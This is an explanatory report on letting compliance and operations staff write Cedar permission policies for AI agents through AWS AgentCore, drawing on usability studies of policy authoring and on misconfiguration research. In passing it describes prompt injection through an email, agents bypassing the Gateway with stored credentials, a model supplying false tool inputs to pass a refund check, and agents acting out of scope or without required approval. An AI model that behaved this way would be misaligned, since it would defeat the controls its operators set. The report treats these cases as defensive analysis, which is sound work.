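# Letting domain experts, not just engineers, specify what AI agents may do

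## How does a permission policy for an AI agent work, and who writes it?

A permission policy for an AI agent is the set of rules that determines which actions the agent may take. An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it act, for example by sending email, changing a customer record or issuing a refund. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, now invites compliance, security and operations staff to write these rules in plain English, which software turns into enforceable code. No one has yet established whether non-engineers can write the rules correctly, which matters because the software strictly enforces even mistaken rules.

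Most relevant research has studied one group at a time: lay users who set permissions for themselves, system administrators who set them for others, or domain experts, such as compliance officers and operations managers, who know the business, legal or clinical rules but do not program for a living. Findings about one group are weak evidence about another, because an administrator who knows the software may not know the refund rules, while an operations manager usually knows the rules but not the software.

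### Where the rule sits

A language model only produces text, so it cannot issue a refund without other software. That software gives the model a list of tools with descriptions. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs. The software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which may then make another call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources on agent permissions, uses the tool call as its unit of analysis because this is where a plan turns into an effect on the outside world. It cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents.

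A company that wants to cap refunds can write the cap into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it starts work. The model will often comply, but nothing forces it to. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* warns that models sometimes confidently invent harmful actions. It adds that they do not reliably distinguish commands from data, so an attacker can hide an instruction in an email that the agent reads (a prompt injection). *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a study of agent actions that go beyond the assigned task, concludes from an incident that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary, and that a person may step in too late once the agent is running on its own.

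The company can instead put the cap between the agent and the tool. A checkpoint there receives every call, compares it with the rules, and either passes it on or refuses it. The comparison doesn't depend on what the model believed or what an attacker told it. Engineers could also write the check into each tool's code, which is more reliable than putting it in a prompt, but AWS argues that checks scattered across many tools become hard to audit.

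AWS sells a checkpoint of this kind under the name Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. AgentCore is its service for running agents, and a component called the Gateway sits between the agent and the tools. An administrator stores rules in a "policy engine" and attaches it to the Gateway, which then blocks every call that no rule permits. When the agent requests the list of available tools, the Gateway also leaves out any tool that the current rules would always refuse, so the tool stays hidden from the model. AWS says the rules cover only traffic that goes through the Gateway. An agent that can reach the payment system another way, such as with a stored password and a command line, can bypass them.

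These rules are set in advance for a whole class of future actions. The main alternative is runtime approval, in which a person allows or refuses each action as the agent proposes it. AWS does not rely on runtime approval as the main control because people tire of approving things. However, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* points out that a rule written in advance may not fit a later case.

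### A refund rule, and how Cedar expresses it

Suppose an operations manager at an online shop writes this sentence:

> The agent may refund up to $500, but not on orders older than 90 days unless a supervisor has approved.

The manager wants to allow a refund if the amount is at most $500 **and** either the order is at most 90 days old **or** a supervisor has approved it. Five example refunds show the results.

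| Amount | Age of order | Supervisor approved | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 30 days | no | allow |
| $200 | 90 days | no | allow |
| $200 | 120 days | no | refuse |
| $200 | 120 days | yes | allow |
| $800 | 10 days | yes | refuse |

AgentCore's rules are written in Cedar, an open-source language for permission policies that AWS designed so that software can analyse the rules mathematically. Each Cedar rule is either a permit rule, which allows the calls that match it, or a forbid rule, which refuses them. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar allows a call if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does, and denies it otherwise. Cedar therefore refuses a call that no rule matches, which is known as default deny, and a single matching forbid rule overrides any number of permits. The order of the rules makes no difference. AWS has mathematically proved that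 Cedar's decision engine has all three properties, as it explains in *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe*.

Here is the manager's rule in Cedar, with a shortened gateway name, illustrative input names and amounts in whole dollars:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool__process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"refund-gateway"
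)
when {
  context.input.amount <= 500 &&
  (context.input.order_age_days <= 90 ||
   context.input.supervisor_approved)
};
```

The first brackets contain the scope, which specifies the caller, the tool and the gateway the call goes through. The `when` part holds the conditions, where `&&` means "and" and `||` means "or".

An engineer could also split this into a permit rule for refunds up to $500 and a forbid rule for orders older than 90 days "unless" a supervisor has approved. The two versions give the same results for the five refunds in the table. But if a colleague adds a second permit rule that allows the best customers refunds up to $1,000, only the split version still blocks their unapproved refunds on old orders, because forbid overrides permit.

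The two versions also behave differently when information is missing. Cedar ignores a rule that hits an error during evaluation, according to *How We Built Cedar*. If an agent requests a $200 refund on a 120-day-old order and the approval input is missing, the single permit rule hits an error, so nothing permits the call and the Gateway refuses it. In the split version, the forbid rule hits the error and is ignored, so the refund goes through.

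AgentCore tries to prevent such errors by checking each policy against a schema, which lists the users, actions, resources and attributes that a policy may refer to. A policy that passes is valid, meaning that it parses and mentions only things that exist, but it may still allow the wrong calls. Semantic correctness is a stronger property. A policy is semantically correct if it allows exactly the calls it should according to a stated reference, such as the table above.

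### Four steps from intent to effect

A person's intent is what they want allowed and refused, including in cases they have not yet considered. Before it can affect a customer's bank account, it has to go from intent to sentence to formal rule to tool call to real effect, and its meaning can change at each step.

The manager's sentence is clear enough for a colleague but leaves at least three things open. "Up to $500" could apply to each refund or to each customer, and three $400 refunds to one customer would be allowed only under the first reading. The 90 days could run from the order or from delivery. "Unless a supervisor has approved" could lift only the age limit, as intended, or every condition before it, in which case the $800 refund in the last row of the table should go through. A colleague would settle these questions by asking or by knowing how the shop works, but a formal rule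 has to specify one reading of each.

AWS's own documentation makes a small mistake in turning a sentence into a formal rule. *Understanding Cedar policies* starts from the requirement that refunds are "limited to $500 or less", but its rule has the condition `amount < 500`, which blocks a refund of exactly $500. A reader can easily miss the mistake because the policy is valid, reads naturally, and gives the right answer on nearly every refund.

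The word "unless" can also mislead. As AWS explains on the same page, an `unless` clause on a forbid rule only lifts that prohibition and never grants permission. In the split version of the refund rule, a supervisor's approval therefore removes the age limit but not the $500 cap, which happens to be what the manager intended. A manager who had meant approval to override every limit would get a rule that contained all the right words but still blocked the $800 refund.

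AgentCore can use a language model for this translation, and it then automatically tests the result for certain logical errors. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys systems that turn written requirements into enforceable checks, and notes that the checks are correct only if the translation preserves the intended restriction.

When a tool call is checked against a formal rule, the rule can refer only to information that reaches the checkpoint. AgentCore builds its schema automatically from the tools' descriptions. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, rules can use mainly the caller's identity and the inputs of the tool being called, though they can also use the current time. If the refund tool takes only an order number and an amount, nobody can write the 90-day condition until an engineer adds the order date as an input, and the manager would have no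 reason to know this.

It also matters who fills in the inputs. AWS distinguishes between facts from the caller's login token, which the model cannot alter, and tool inputs, which come from the model. It argues that the checkpoint rejects unexpected inputs in any case. This is a good argument for the refund amount, because the payment system pays out the same number that the rule checked. It works less well for the age of the order or the approval, which are statements about the world. If the model enters 60 days for an order that is 120 days old, the rule above will let the refund through. Someone has to make sure that the order date comes from the order database and the approval from a supervisor.

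AWS released a partial remedy in 2026 called Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to the agent's earlier actions. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives an example in which an agent may sell shares only if, within the previous hour, an approval tool returned "approved" for the same stock and number of shares. A refund rule built this way would depend on a recorded approval rather than the model's claim that one was given. But the record covers only a single session (one series of related calls), and a rule can check at most the previous 24 hours. If a supervisor approved a refund on Monday and the agent tried to issue it on Wednesday, the approval would be too old for the rule to count.

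An agent's tool calls can each be decided correctly and still add up to the wrong result. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) repeats an AWS example in which a company caps an agent's transfers at $5,000 in total, and the agent sends three transfers of $2,000 at once. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when each request arrives, so $6,000 leaves the account. If it adds up requested transfers, the third one fails. The two rules differ by one word, and in plain English both would probably be written as "no more than $5,000 in total".

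Retries cause a similar problem. Zhou and Zhang describe agents that repeat an operation because they can't tell whether the first attempt worked. An agent could issue two $400 refunds for the same broken kettle without violating a cap of $500 per refund. Zhou and Zhang also point out that one action can trigger effects in other tools and services, which a check on the original call does not cover.

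Dogwood also can't enforce the manager's sentence if it is read as a limit per customer. AWS warns that counts restart with each new session and that the caller supplies the session's identifier. A monthly limit on what one customer may receive needs a running total kept elsewhere, most likely in the refund system.

### Whom the vendors and researchers have in mind

AWS has given different accounts of who writes these rules. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025), which introduced the preview in December 2025, presented plain-English authoring as a help to "development, compliance, and security teams". AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), which announced the general release of 3 March 2026, dropped developers from the list. It described a product for "security, compliance, and operations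 teams", who could define which tools an agent may use, and with what inputs, without changing the agent's code. The product guide, AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, is more cautious. It describes developers writing most of the policies, in English or in Cedar, while security and compliance teams audit the results, which takes a different and less demanding skill.

Academic work has mostly focused on policies written by individual users. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems in which users set permissions for their own agents, and tried out five commercial agents. They exclude what they call product-level policies, which apply to everyone who uses a given agent. The refund rule is rightly one of these, since a customer who wants money back should not set the limit. The survey therefore contains little directly about domain experts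 in companies, but it is a good guide to how a person's wishes can become an enforced rule.

The map has three parts: how the user states a policy, how the system turns that statement into internal rules, and how it enforces those rules. The table below groups the 21 systems by how the user states a policy, and one system appears in two rows.

| How the user states the policy | Systems |
|---|---|
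| Not at all | 5 |
| In natural language | 6 |
| With security labels, such as "private" and "public" | 3 |
| By choosing from fixed options, such as "always" or "never" | 5 |
| With structured rules | 2 |
| With arbitrary code | 1 |

Of the six systems that accept natural language, four use an AI model to compile the user's words into internal rules, as AgentCore does. In the five systems where users state nothing, the system predicts the policy from the task and its context. Twelve of the 21 systems enforce the policy with automatic checks that involve neither AI nor a human decision. Most of the others leave at least part of the judgement to a language model.

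Michael and Roesner looked for three properties: little effort for the user, a formal basis for the rules, and enforcement that always gives the same answer to the same call. They conclude that no system fully achieves all three. But they list one system, FORGE, under each property, so the gap may be a little narrower than they suggest. Two other gaps look more certain. No project had formally verified the software that enforces its policies, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Being unable to change permissions would be a problem for a company, because its refund rules change often.

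The commercial agents allowed changes, but they tended to offer a choice between constant approval requests and an AI reviewer that users could barely control. Michael and Roesner found that ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that a permission setting covered, while its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings at all. With its "Needs approval" setting on, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking. The researchers reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic, Claude's developer, on 2 July. People who write rules for agents, expert or not, therefore can't assume that the software enforces what a setting's label says. Vendors change these products often, so the details may be out of date.

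### The case for domain experts as authors, and the case against

The best argument for letting domain experts write the rules is that they know the work. The operations manager knows why the limit is 90 days and which exceptions the shop makes every week. An engineer writing the rule has to interpret the manager's intent and may resolve an ambiguity without noticing it. A checkpoint outside the agent's code lets the manager change a rule directly, without touching the program. Writing rules in plain English makes this easier still. Michael and Roesner observe that natural language avoids both the narrowness of fixed menus and the effort of learning a formal language.

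AWS adds that experts can at least read the finished policy. Its example is a Cedar rule that gives bulk discounts to platinum customers who order at least 50 items, except on limited-edition and seasonal products. AWS says auditors without a technical background can understand it. This is plausible for that rule, because its `unless` clause states exceptions the way people do. But AWS has a product to sell and reports no test with such auditors.

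The same post also contains some of the best arguments for the other side. It calls natural language "too ambiguous for security-critical infrastructure" and shows that intuition can badly mislead even a careful reader. In one example, a rule allows bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items unless the product is a limited edition. Someone then changes the exception so that it also requires an order of more than 200 items. The edit looks stricter because it adds a condition, but it loosens the rule, allowing a discount on an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old rule refused. Programmers make this kind of mistake too, but they have had more practice at looking for it.

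Making a rule precise enough to enforce tends to make it hard for non-experts to check, a tension that Surapani and colleagues regard as unresolved. Errors that allow too much also take longer to notice than errors that refuse too much. Customers complain within days if the manager's rule wrongly refuses them, but they have no reason to mention a mistake that benefits them.

Having engineers write the policy instead does not solve the problem. An engineer will probably notice that `< 500` should be `<= 500`, that the order date has to come from the database, and that two refund requests can arrive at once, but cannot tell from the code whether the 90 days should run from the order or from delivery.

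## How often do permissions in use differ from what was intended?

To be useful, domain experts only need to write rules about as well as the administrators and developers who set permissions today, and those specialists make many mistakes. In a 2026 study of 789 cloud applications, nearly half had permissions they did not need. Such figures are only a rough benchmark, because the large studies of specialists compared permissions with a guideline or a program's needs rather than with what the owners said they wanted.

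### Unused, rule-breaking and unwanted permissions

Researchers count three different things when they look for excess permissions. The shop's refund agent could have all three.

| What researchers count | Example | How they find it |
|---|---|---|
| Unused permissions | The agent may cancel orders but never has | Compare the policy with activity logs or code |
| Permissions that break a written rule | The security handbook caps refunds by agents at $300, but the policy allows $500 | Compare the policy with the handbook |
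| Unwanted permissions | The agent may refund an order 95 days after purchase, because the rule counts from delivery and the manager meant purchase | Ask the manager |

Only a count of unwanted permissions measures a mismatch with intent. The manager may want the agent to keep a permission it has never used, such as the ability to cancel orders in case of a product recall. The manager may also want the agent to have a permission that the handbook forbids, because the handbook may be out of date or the manager may have an exemption from it. The late refund would appear in neither of the other counts, because the agent issues such refunds every week and no handbook forbids them. Asking the manager can also reveal that the agent lacks a permission it should have.

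Treating unused permissions as unwanted can remove access that people still need. AWS has a tool that shows when someone last used a permission and can write a tighter policy from recent activity. *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025), a guide for administrators, recommends the tool but warns that the generated policy may be too strict. A policy based on activity in March, for example, could leave out a permission that the accounts team needs every December.

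### Firewalls and cloud applications

A firewall controls which network traffic may enter or leave an organisation, and professional administrators usually write its rules. Avishai Wool published the first measurement of their mistakes in 2004, using 37 rule sets from companies. In *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited* (2009), he repeated the study with 84 rule sets from 2003–2005, checking for 36 types of error. He did not know what each company wanted its firewall to do, so he counted clear violations of established security guidelines.

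Wool found that 42% of the firewalls let in Microsoft file-sharing traffic from outside, a common route for computer worms at the time. More than 60% had a rule that let some source send any kind of traffic to any destination. In over 80%, more than 256 machines could send email directly outside the network, although Wool concedes this may suit a small company.

Larger sets of rules had more errors. Wool measured the complexity *C* of one brand of firewall by multiplying the number of rules by the number of network connections, then adding the number of machines and groups that the rules could refer to. For the other brand, he used the length of the configuration file. The number of error types was then roughly:

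> errors ≈ 8 × log₁₀(*C*) − 10

A firewall with a complexity of 100 would have about 6 types of error, and one with a complexity of 1,000 would have about 14. Wool recommends several small firewalls instead of one large one, and the same reasoning supports giving each AI agent its own small policy instead of writing one large policy for all of them. But the evidence is only a correlation, and companies with complicated networks may have more errors for other reasons.

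Newer software did not help much either. In the 2004 study, firewalls running newer versions had slightly fewer configuration errors, which Wool attributes to safer default settings. The later study covered only rules that administrators wrote themselves, and newer versions made no significant difference.

The sample probably overstates the problem. It came from organisations that were buying software to audit their firewalls, some of them because their rules had become unmanageable. The data is also more than 20 years old.

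In a newer study of cloud computing, *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) examined 789 applications from public repositories on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The applications were written for AWS Lambda, a service that runs small programs called functions on demand. Their software lists the calls each function makes to other cloud services, looks up which permissions those calls need, and compares them with what the developer granted. This method counts unused permissions, but it relies on code instead of activity logs, so the permissions for a task that runs once a year still count as needed.

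Yeboah-Duako and Datta report that 47.7% of 789 applications had more permissions than they needed. The median application had nine permissions and needed one. They also give two averages, 419 and 683 permissions per application, but a few very large grants inflate these, so the median is a better guide.

Much of the excess came from shortcuts. About 89% of the applications used a single policy for all their functions, and 23% used wildcards, symbols that grant a whole group of permissions at once. In one task-list application, each of five functions needed one permission and received six, so the function that displayed the tasks could also delete them. When the researchers tested reduced permissions in a few applications, they found only one function that broke because their software had removed a permission the function needed. But the sample consists of public code, and companies may manage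 their own accounts more carefully.

Neither study measures how often specialists fail to get the permissions they intended. A developer may grant extra permissions on purpose to save time later, and a company may have good reasons to ignore a guideline. The true rate of mismatch could therefore be well below these figures. It could also be higher, because neither method detects a rule that follows every guideline and is used daily but doesn't match what the specialist intended.

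### Asking people what they wanted

The best evidence on unwanted permissions comes from lay users. Madejski, Johnson and Bellovin recruited 65 Columbia University students in late 2010 for *A Study of Privacy Settings Errors in an Online Social Network*. The students considered 12 kinds of information, such as posts about family, religion or alcohol, and four audiences, from friends to strangers. For each combination, they said whether they wanted to show the information, wanted to hide it, or did not care.

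The researchers' software then searched each student's Facebook activity for keywords and used four test profiles to check what each audience could see. It flagged every apparent conflict, and the student decided whether it was a real mistake. The student's judgment was essential because a keyword search might classify a post about a bar exam as one about alcohol.

All 65 students confirmed at least one mistake, and together they confirmed 1,191, about 18 each. In 778 cases Facebook showed something the student wanted to hide, and in 413 it hid something the student wanted to show. Yet 95% of the students had said beforehand that their settings reflected their attitude to privacy.

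These numbers measure how many people had made mistakes, but not what share of settings were wrong. A slightly later study by Liu and colleagues, summarised by Madejski and colleagues, comes closer to measuring that share. In 2011, Liu and colleagues asked Facebook users to name the ideal audience for ten of their photos, and the actual setting was different for 63% of the photos.

Facebook has since changed its privacy controls several times, but the problem has persisted. In *Misalignments and Demographic Differences in Expected and Actual Privacy Settings on Facebook* (2025), Lowens, Scarnecchia and colleagues surveyed 195 American users in early 2023. A browser extension read 18 of each user's settings, and the users said what they thought each one was. Every user got at least one wrong, and on average they got 5.74 of the 18 wrong, counting "I don't know" as wrong. Users often believed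 their settings were more restrictive than they were.

This study measured what people believed about their settings, which is slightly different from what they wanted. Someone may know that their friends list is public and dislike it, or be wrong about a setting they don't care about.

The students' error rates on Facebook are a poor basis for estimating those of domain experts. Setting permissions correctly is part of a compliance officer's job, whereas many Facebook users had probably never changed the default settings. The students' misplaced confidence is more relevant, because it suggests that an author's satisfaction with a policy is weak evidence that the policy is right.

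### The Microsoft storage link

People with technical training also grant access they don't mean to. In *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the cloud security company Wiz describes a case it discovered in 2023.

Microsoft's AI researchers wanted to let the public download some image-recognition models from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Azure lets users create a link that carries its own permissions. The user chooses what the link covers (from a single file to a whole storage account), what people may do with it, and when it expires. The public only needed to read the model files, but the link let anyone who had it read, overwrite or delete everything in the storage account.

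The link first appeared in a public GitHub repository on 20 July 2020, with an expiry date of 5 October 2021. On 6 October 2021 someone extended it to 2051. Wiz found the link on 22 June 2023 while scanning the internet for exposed data, and Microsoft disabled it two days later. It had given access to 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers, passwords, and more than 30,000 internal messages. Microsoft (2023) said the link exposed no customer data.

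Two safeguards could have caught the mistake. An administrator could have inspected the storage account, but it looked private because the user's own computer creates such links and Azure kept no record of them. Microsoft also scans public code for such links and found this one, but wrongly marked it as a false alarm.

In *SoK*, a review of 49 publications on tools for writing access rules, Jayasundara, Arachchilage and Russello (2023) blame the storage account's administrator. Microsoft says one of its researchers shared the link by accident. If so, the person responsible was more like a domain expert, skilled at something other than managing access.

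The dates show how much longer excess access can go unnoticed than missing access. Someone renewed the link the day after it expired, probably because downloads had stopped working. The excess access lasted almost three years because it didn't interfere with anyone's work. People usually discover a mistake like this only when someone looks for it or abuses it.

People may care more about excess access than about wrongly blocked access once they see the errors. The students in the study by Madejski and colleagues said they would act on 30% of the cases in which Facebook showed too much, but only 15% of those in which it hid too much.

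### What AI agents can do in practice

Researchers do not appear to have asked the owners of deployed AI agents what they wanted, permission by permission. The evidence consists of technical measurements of what agents can do and surveys of managers, mostly conducted by companies that sell security products.

Agents often receive more tools than they need. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), GitHub's official connector for agents offers more than 90 tools, including one that deletes files, and most agent software gives users no easy way to pick a safe subset. If the provider adds a tool later, most agents gain access to it automatically. A default-deny policy would block the new tool only if its permit rules name each allowed tool, because a rule that permits "all GitHub tools" would also permit the new one.

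*We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) examined 2,562 connectors and found that 1,438 used network functions and 1,237 used system resources. This shows that many agents could do real damage if their permissions were wrong, but not that the access was excessive, since a weather tool, for example, has to use the network.

Permissions can also outlast the task they were meant for. When Michael and Roesner tested Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork, new sessions did not inherit permissions from earlier ones. But old sessions stayed in the app's history, and reopening one restored its permissions.

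Many developers don't seem to write down any limits for their agents. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) examined 6,145 instruction files for coding agents and found that fewer than 1% declared permission limits. Madatha calls this figure only indicative, because it rests on 31 confirmed cases and an unreliable search method, and developers can set limits elsewhere. A firmer finding is that about 10% of the files were exact copies of files in unrelated projects, so their instructions may not suit the projects they were copied into.

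Surveys suggest that companies are giving agents more freedom without checking their permissions carefully. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, apparently by the security vendor Illumio. In it, 70% said they now let AI take actions that would have required human approval a year earlier. Only a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls on AI, making it the least popular answer. Another vendor, Syskit, found that only 43% of organisations with agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permission review, according to *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026).

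A survey for the vendor Cequence Security comes closest to measuring how often permissions differ from what was intended. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports that 65% of 202 technology and security leaders had seen agents act outside their intended scope. This is the share of companies with at least one incident, so it does not show how many permissions were wrong. An agent can also misuse a permission that its owner had good reason to grant.

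The same leaders were about as confident as the Facebook students. Ninety-four percent were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% said they gave agents the minimum necessary. All three vendors benefit from alarming results, so the exact percentages deserve some suspicion.

Even less is known about agents that business staff build themselves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents and their safety features, describes one such product, HubSpot's Breeze. Users create an agent by filling in a template, without writing code, and decide whether its actions need approval. Approval is on by default, but an agent that starts automatically, for example when a customer record changes, can run without it. A sales manager who turns approval off for such an agent is in effect writing a rule for a whole class of future actions,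 and may not think of it as a rule.

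## Which mistakes do people make in policy-writing tools, and which designs reduce them?

The best-measured mistake in policy-writing tools is failing to see how one rule affects another. In a 2009 experiment with file permissions, students got a third of such tasks right in the standard Windows dialog and 70% in a redesigned system. Most of the gain came from changing which rule wins when two rules conflict, and less from a clearer display. For other common mistakes, such as leaving out a condition that a form has no field for, researchers offer plausible examples but have rarely measured how often they happen.

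### Four common mistakes

Jayasundara and colleagues reviewed 49 publications, 16 of which present tools that let administrators write or view access rules without learning a policy language. The mistakes they discuss fall into four main types, shown here with examples from the online shop.

| Mistake | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the wrong scope | The manager lets "Customer service" approve late refunds, forgetting that the group includes temporary staff | Researchers expected it but did not see it in their trials |
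| Not knowing the default | The manager writes a forbid rule for every tool the agent should not use, although the system already refuses them | Seen in very small trials |
| Missing a group's rule or a conflict | The manager permits a late refund for one loyal customer, but a forbid rule for all customers still blocks it | Measured in experiments |
| Dropping a condition | The form has no field for the age of an order, so the manager permits all refunds up to $500 | Inferred from what the tools leave out |

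Dropping a condition can defeat the point of a rule, while superfluous forbid rules usually only make a policy longer. Jayasundara and colleagues imagine an administrator who wants to let Bob use a computer between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. If the tool has no field for conditions, the administrator may simply let Bob use it at any hour. A medical rule such as "Doctors may read a patient's records to prescribe medicine, if the patient agrees" could lose both its purpose and its condition, which would let any doctor read any patient's records for any reason.

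Inconsistent wording can also widen a rule. Some forms make authors type the name of each resource, so an author might enter "patient's records" in one rule and "records", which could cover far more, in the next. According to Jayasundara and colleagues, none of the tools gave authors adequate feedback on where a mistake was, how serious it was and how to fix it. Authors may then resort to trial and error and add new mistakes.

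### Scientists who wrote their own rules

In this literature, the people most like domain experts are scientists who share computers and data with other institutions. They know who should have access, but few of them know much about security. Brostoff, Sasse and colleagues built a policy editor for them, described in *R-What?*. It produced policies for PERMIS, which gives permissions to roles such as "staff" and, like Cedar, denies access by default. The editor had one window for each part of a policy, so nobody had to write code.

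In the first trial, three researchers at University College London (two computer scientists and an anthropologist) had 15 minutes to enter a simple policy that the experimenter could enter in 5. None of them finished, and one who received extra time was still working after 30 minutes. The editor's labels used technical terms from PERMIS, and nobody understood "SOA" (source of authority), which means a person who may assign roles. One participant confused the window for users with the window for resources. The paper's title comes from a participant's reaction to the term RBAC (role-based access control).

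The specification also said to keep out people from Germany. PERMIS would have excluded them without any rule, but the only participant who reached this step tried to exclude them explicitly. Jayasundara and colleagues cite this study as showing that participants wrote redundant deny rules, although one participant is weak evidence for that.

The team next revised the labels, first replacing "Subject" with "Users". This suggested individual people, but PERMIS expects an institution or department there, so they then tried "Where users are from". In a questionnaire, correct answers about this label rose from 44% to 100%, and the average across all labels rose from 58% to 87%. Only eight of about 290 people invited replied, but all eight scored higher with the newer labels. Renaming the windows needed very little programming.

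Five postgraduates tried the final version. They had 40 minutes to complete two policies, which took the experimenter 7 minutes in total. On average they completed 80% of the first policy, though only two of the five finished it. The reported average for the second policy was 75%, but this leaves out a participant who gave up before reaching it. Counting that person as zero lowers the average to 60%.

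The participants did worst on the most important section, users' privileges, which specifies what each type of user may do. Only two of five completed it correctly. Its label had done well in the questionnaire, so a clear label was evidently not enough to prevent mistakes.

They did better with PERMIS's default of refusing everything, and four of the five passed the test on this point. The new version explained the default and disabled the "Exclude" button until the author had included something to exclude from. A policy tool for AI agents could use the same design, for example by offering a forbid rule only when an existing permit rule would otherwise allow the call.

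Brostoff and colleagues worried most about scope errors, such as a policy author granting access to the whole of Salford University instead of one of its institutes. They saw no such errors, and reported that participants misunderstood what a part of the policy was for, rather than how much it covered. Jayasundara and colleagues still cite the study as evidence that novices often misjudge scope. The trials had only three and five participants, so they can't show whether the mistake is common or rare.

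### Does showing the effective permission help?

An effective permission is what a person can do once the system has combined all the rules. Many researchers have tried to reduce mistakes by showing policy authors the effective permissions their rules produce, because a list of rules can be misleading. Roy Maxion and Robert Reeder, who designed Salmon, an alternative to the Windows XP file-permission dialog, had already found that policy authors struggled to detect and resolve conflicts between rules.

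A task from a later experiment shows why. Participants had to give Jana, a teaching assistant, permission to edit a handout. She belonged to one group that was allowed to edit it and another that was denied, and in Windows the denial overrides the permission. Many participants added a rule that allowed Jana to edit the file, saw it in the list, and assumed they had finished, but the group's denial still blocked her. Windows could display her effective permission, but only after three more clicks.

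The Expandable Grid is a table with people along the top, files down the side, and coloured squares that show the effective permissions, green for access and red for no access. According to CERIAS's *Expandable Grids*, policy authors who use the table don't have to work out how rules interact.

The first results seemed to confirm this. *Expandable grids for visualizing and authoring computer security policies* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2008) compared the Grid with the Windows dialog in a study of 36 people, who were engineering undergraduates according to Endert's *Visualization* (2009). Bauer's slides, *Why Usability Can't Be Just Skin Deep* (2009), list 18 accuracy comparisons. The Grid was ahead in 13, level in two and behind in three. In two of the comparisons, nobody succeeded with the Windows dialog, while 61% and 89% succeeded with the Grid.

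But as Bauer points out, the researchers had also changed how the Grid system resolved conflicts, so that the most recent rule won. When an author clicked on a red square, the new rule therefore took effect immediately. The experiment could not show whether the display or the new conflict rule had helped.

A second experiment separated the two. In *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability*, Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2009) recruited 54 students of science, engineering or mathematics who used computers daily but had never been system administrators. After about 10 minutes of training, the students played a teaching assistant who looks after a music department's files.

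One group of 18 used the Windows dialog. Another used the Grid with the Windows conflict rule, under which a denial wins unless the other rule is about a more specific file or folder. The last group used the Grid with a new conflict rule, under which the more specific rule wins and a denial wins only if neither is more specific. For example, a rule about Jana would override a rule about her group. The researchers counted a task as correct only if the participant reached the goal without making unnecessary changes. The table shows the percentage of participants who completed each of the six tasks on rule conflicts.

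| Task | Windows dialog | Grid, Windows conflict rule | Grid, new conflict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jana: give her access that a group rule denies | 44 | 11 | 89 |
| Pablo: the same problem with other files | 39 | 22 | 72 |
| Charles: keep his access when he joins a group that lacks it | 0 | 6 | 56 |
| Kent: remove his access when he joins such a group | 78 | 88 | 50 |
| Lance: block him from a file that his group may read | 0 | 39 | 94 |
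| Adria: the reverse of Lance's task | 39 | 83 | 61 |
| All six tasks | 33 | 42 | 70 |

The display alone raised the overall success rate by about 8 percentage points, from 36 to 45 correct attempts out of 108. The researchers did not test whether this difference could be due to chance. The new conflict rule added another 29 points. *More than skin deep* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2011), a later version of the paper, reports that the choice of conflict rule made a statistically significant difference in five of the six tasks.

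The display helped a lot in some tasks and seems to have done harm in others. It more than doubled the success rate in the Adria task, where the Windows conflict rule already gave the intended result and participants needed to see that it did. In the Jana task, however, only two people succeeded with the Grid and the Windows conflict rule, compared with eight in the ordinary dialog. Participants could see that Jana's squares were red, but clicking on them didn't change the color because the group's denial still took precedence. They had to change the rule for the whole group or remove Jana from it. Showing the effective permission therefore helps people notice a problem, but they also need an obvious way to fix it.

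The easier conflict rule was also riskier in one task. Kent was supposed to lose access when he joined a group, but under the new rule he kept his old personal permission unless the policy author noticed it. Half of the participants using the new rule got this task wrong, compared with about one in eight of those who used the Grid with the Windows conflict rule. Reeder and colleagues consider the risk acceptable for many uses because the Grid makes old permissions easier to spot. They also say they do not know how often each kind of task comes up in practice, so the overall figure of 70% depends on their choice of tasks.

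Cedar's convention that forbid overrides permit is safer for Kent's task, but it creates Jana's problem. If the shop forbids refunds on old orders and the manager then permits one for a loyal customer, the Gateway will still refuse it until the manager adds the exception to the forbid rule. The tool should therefore show which forbid rule caused the refusal. Otherwise, the manager would be in the same position as the students who clicked on red squares.

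### Free text, forms, templates, grids and graphs

Rules can conflict in any of these designs. The choice of design affects the other mistakes more, because it determines what an author can express.

| Design | What an author can say | Mistakes it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | Anything | Ambiguous wording, and sentences that software misreads |
| Form | Whatever has a field | Dropped conditions, inconsistent names, needless denials |
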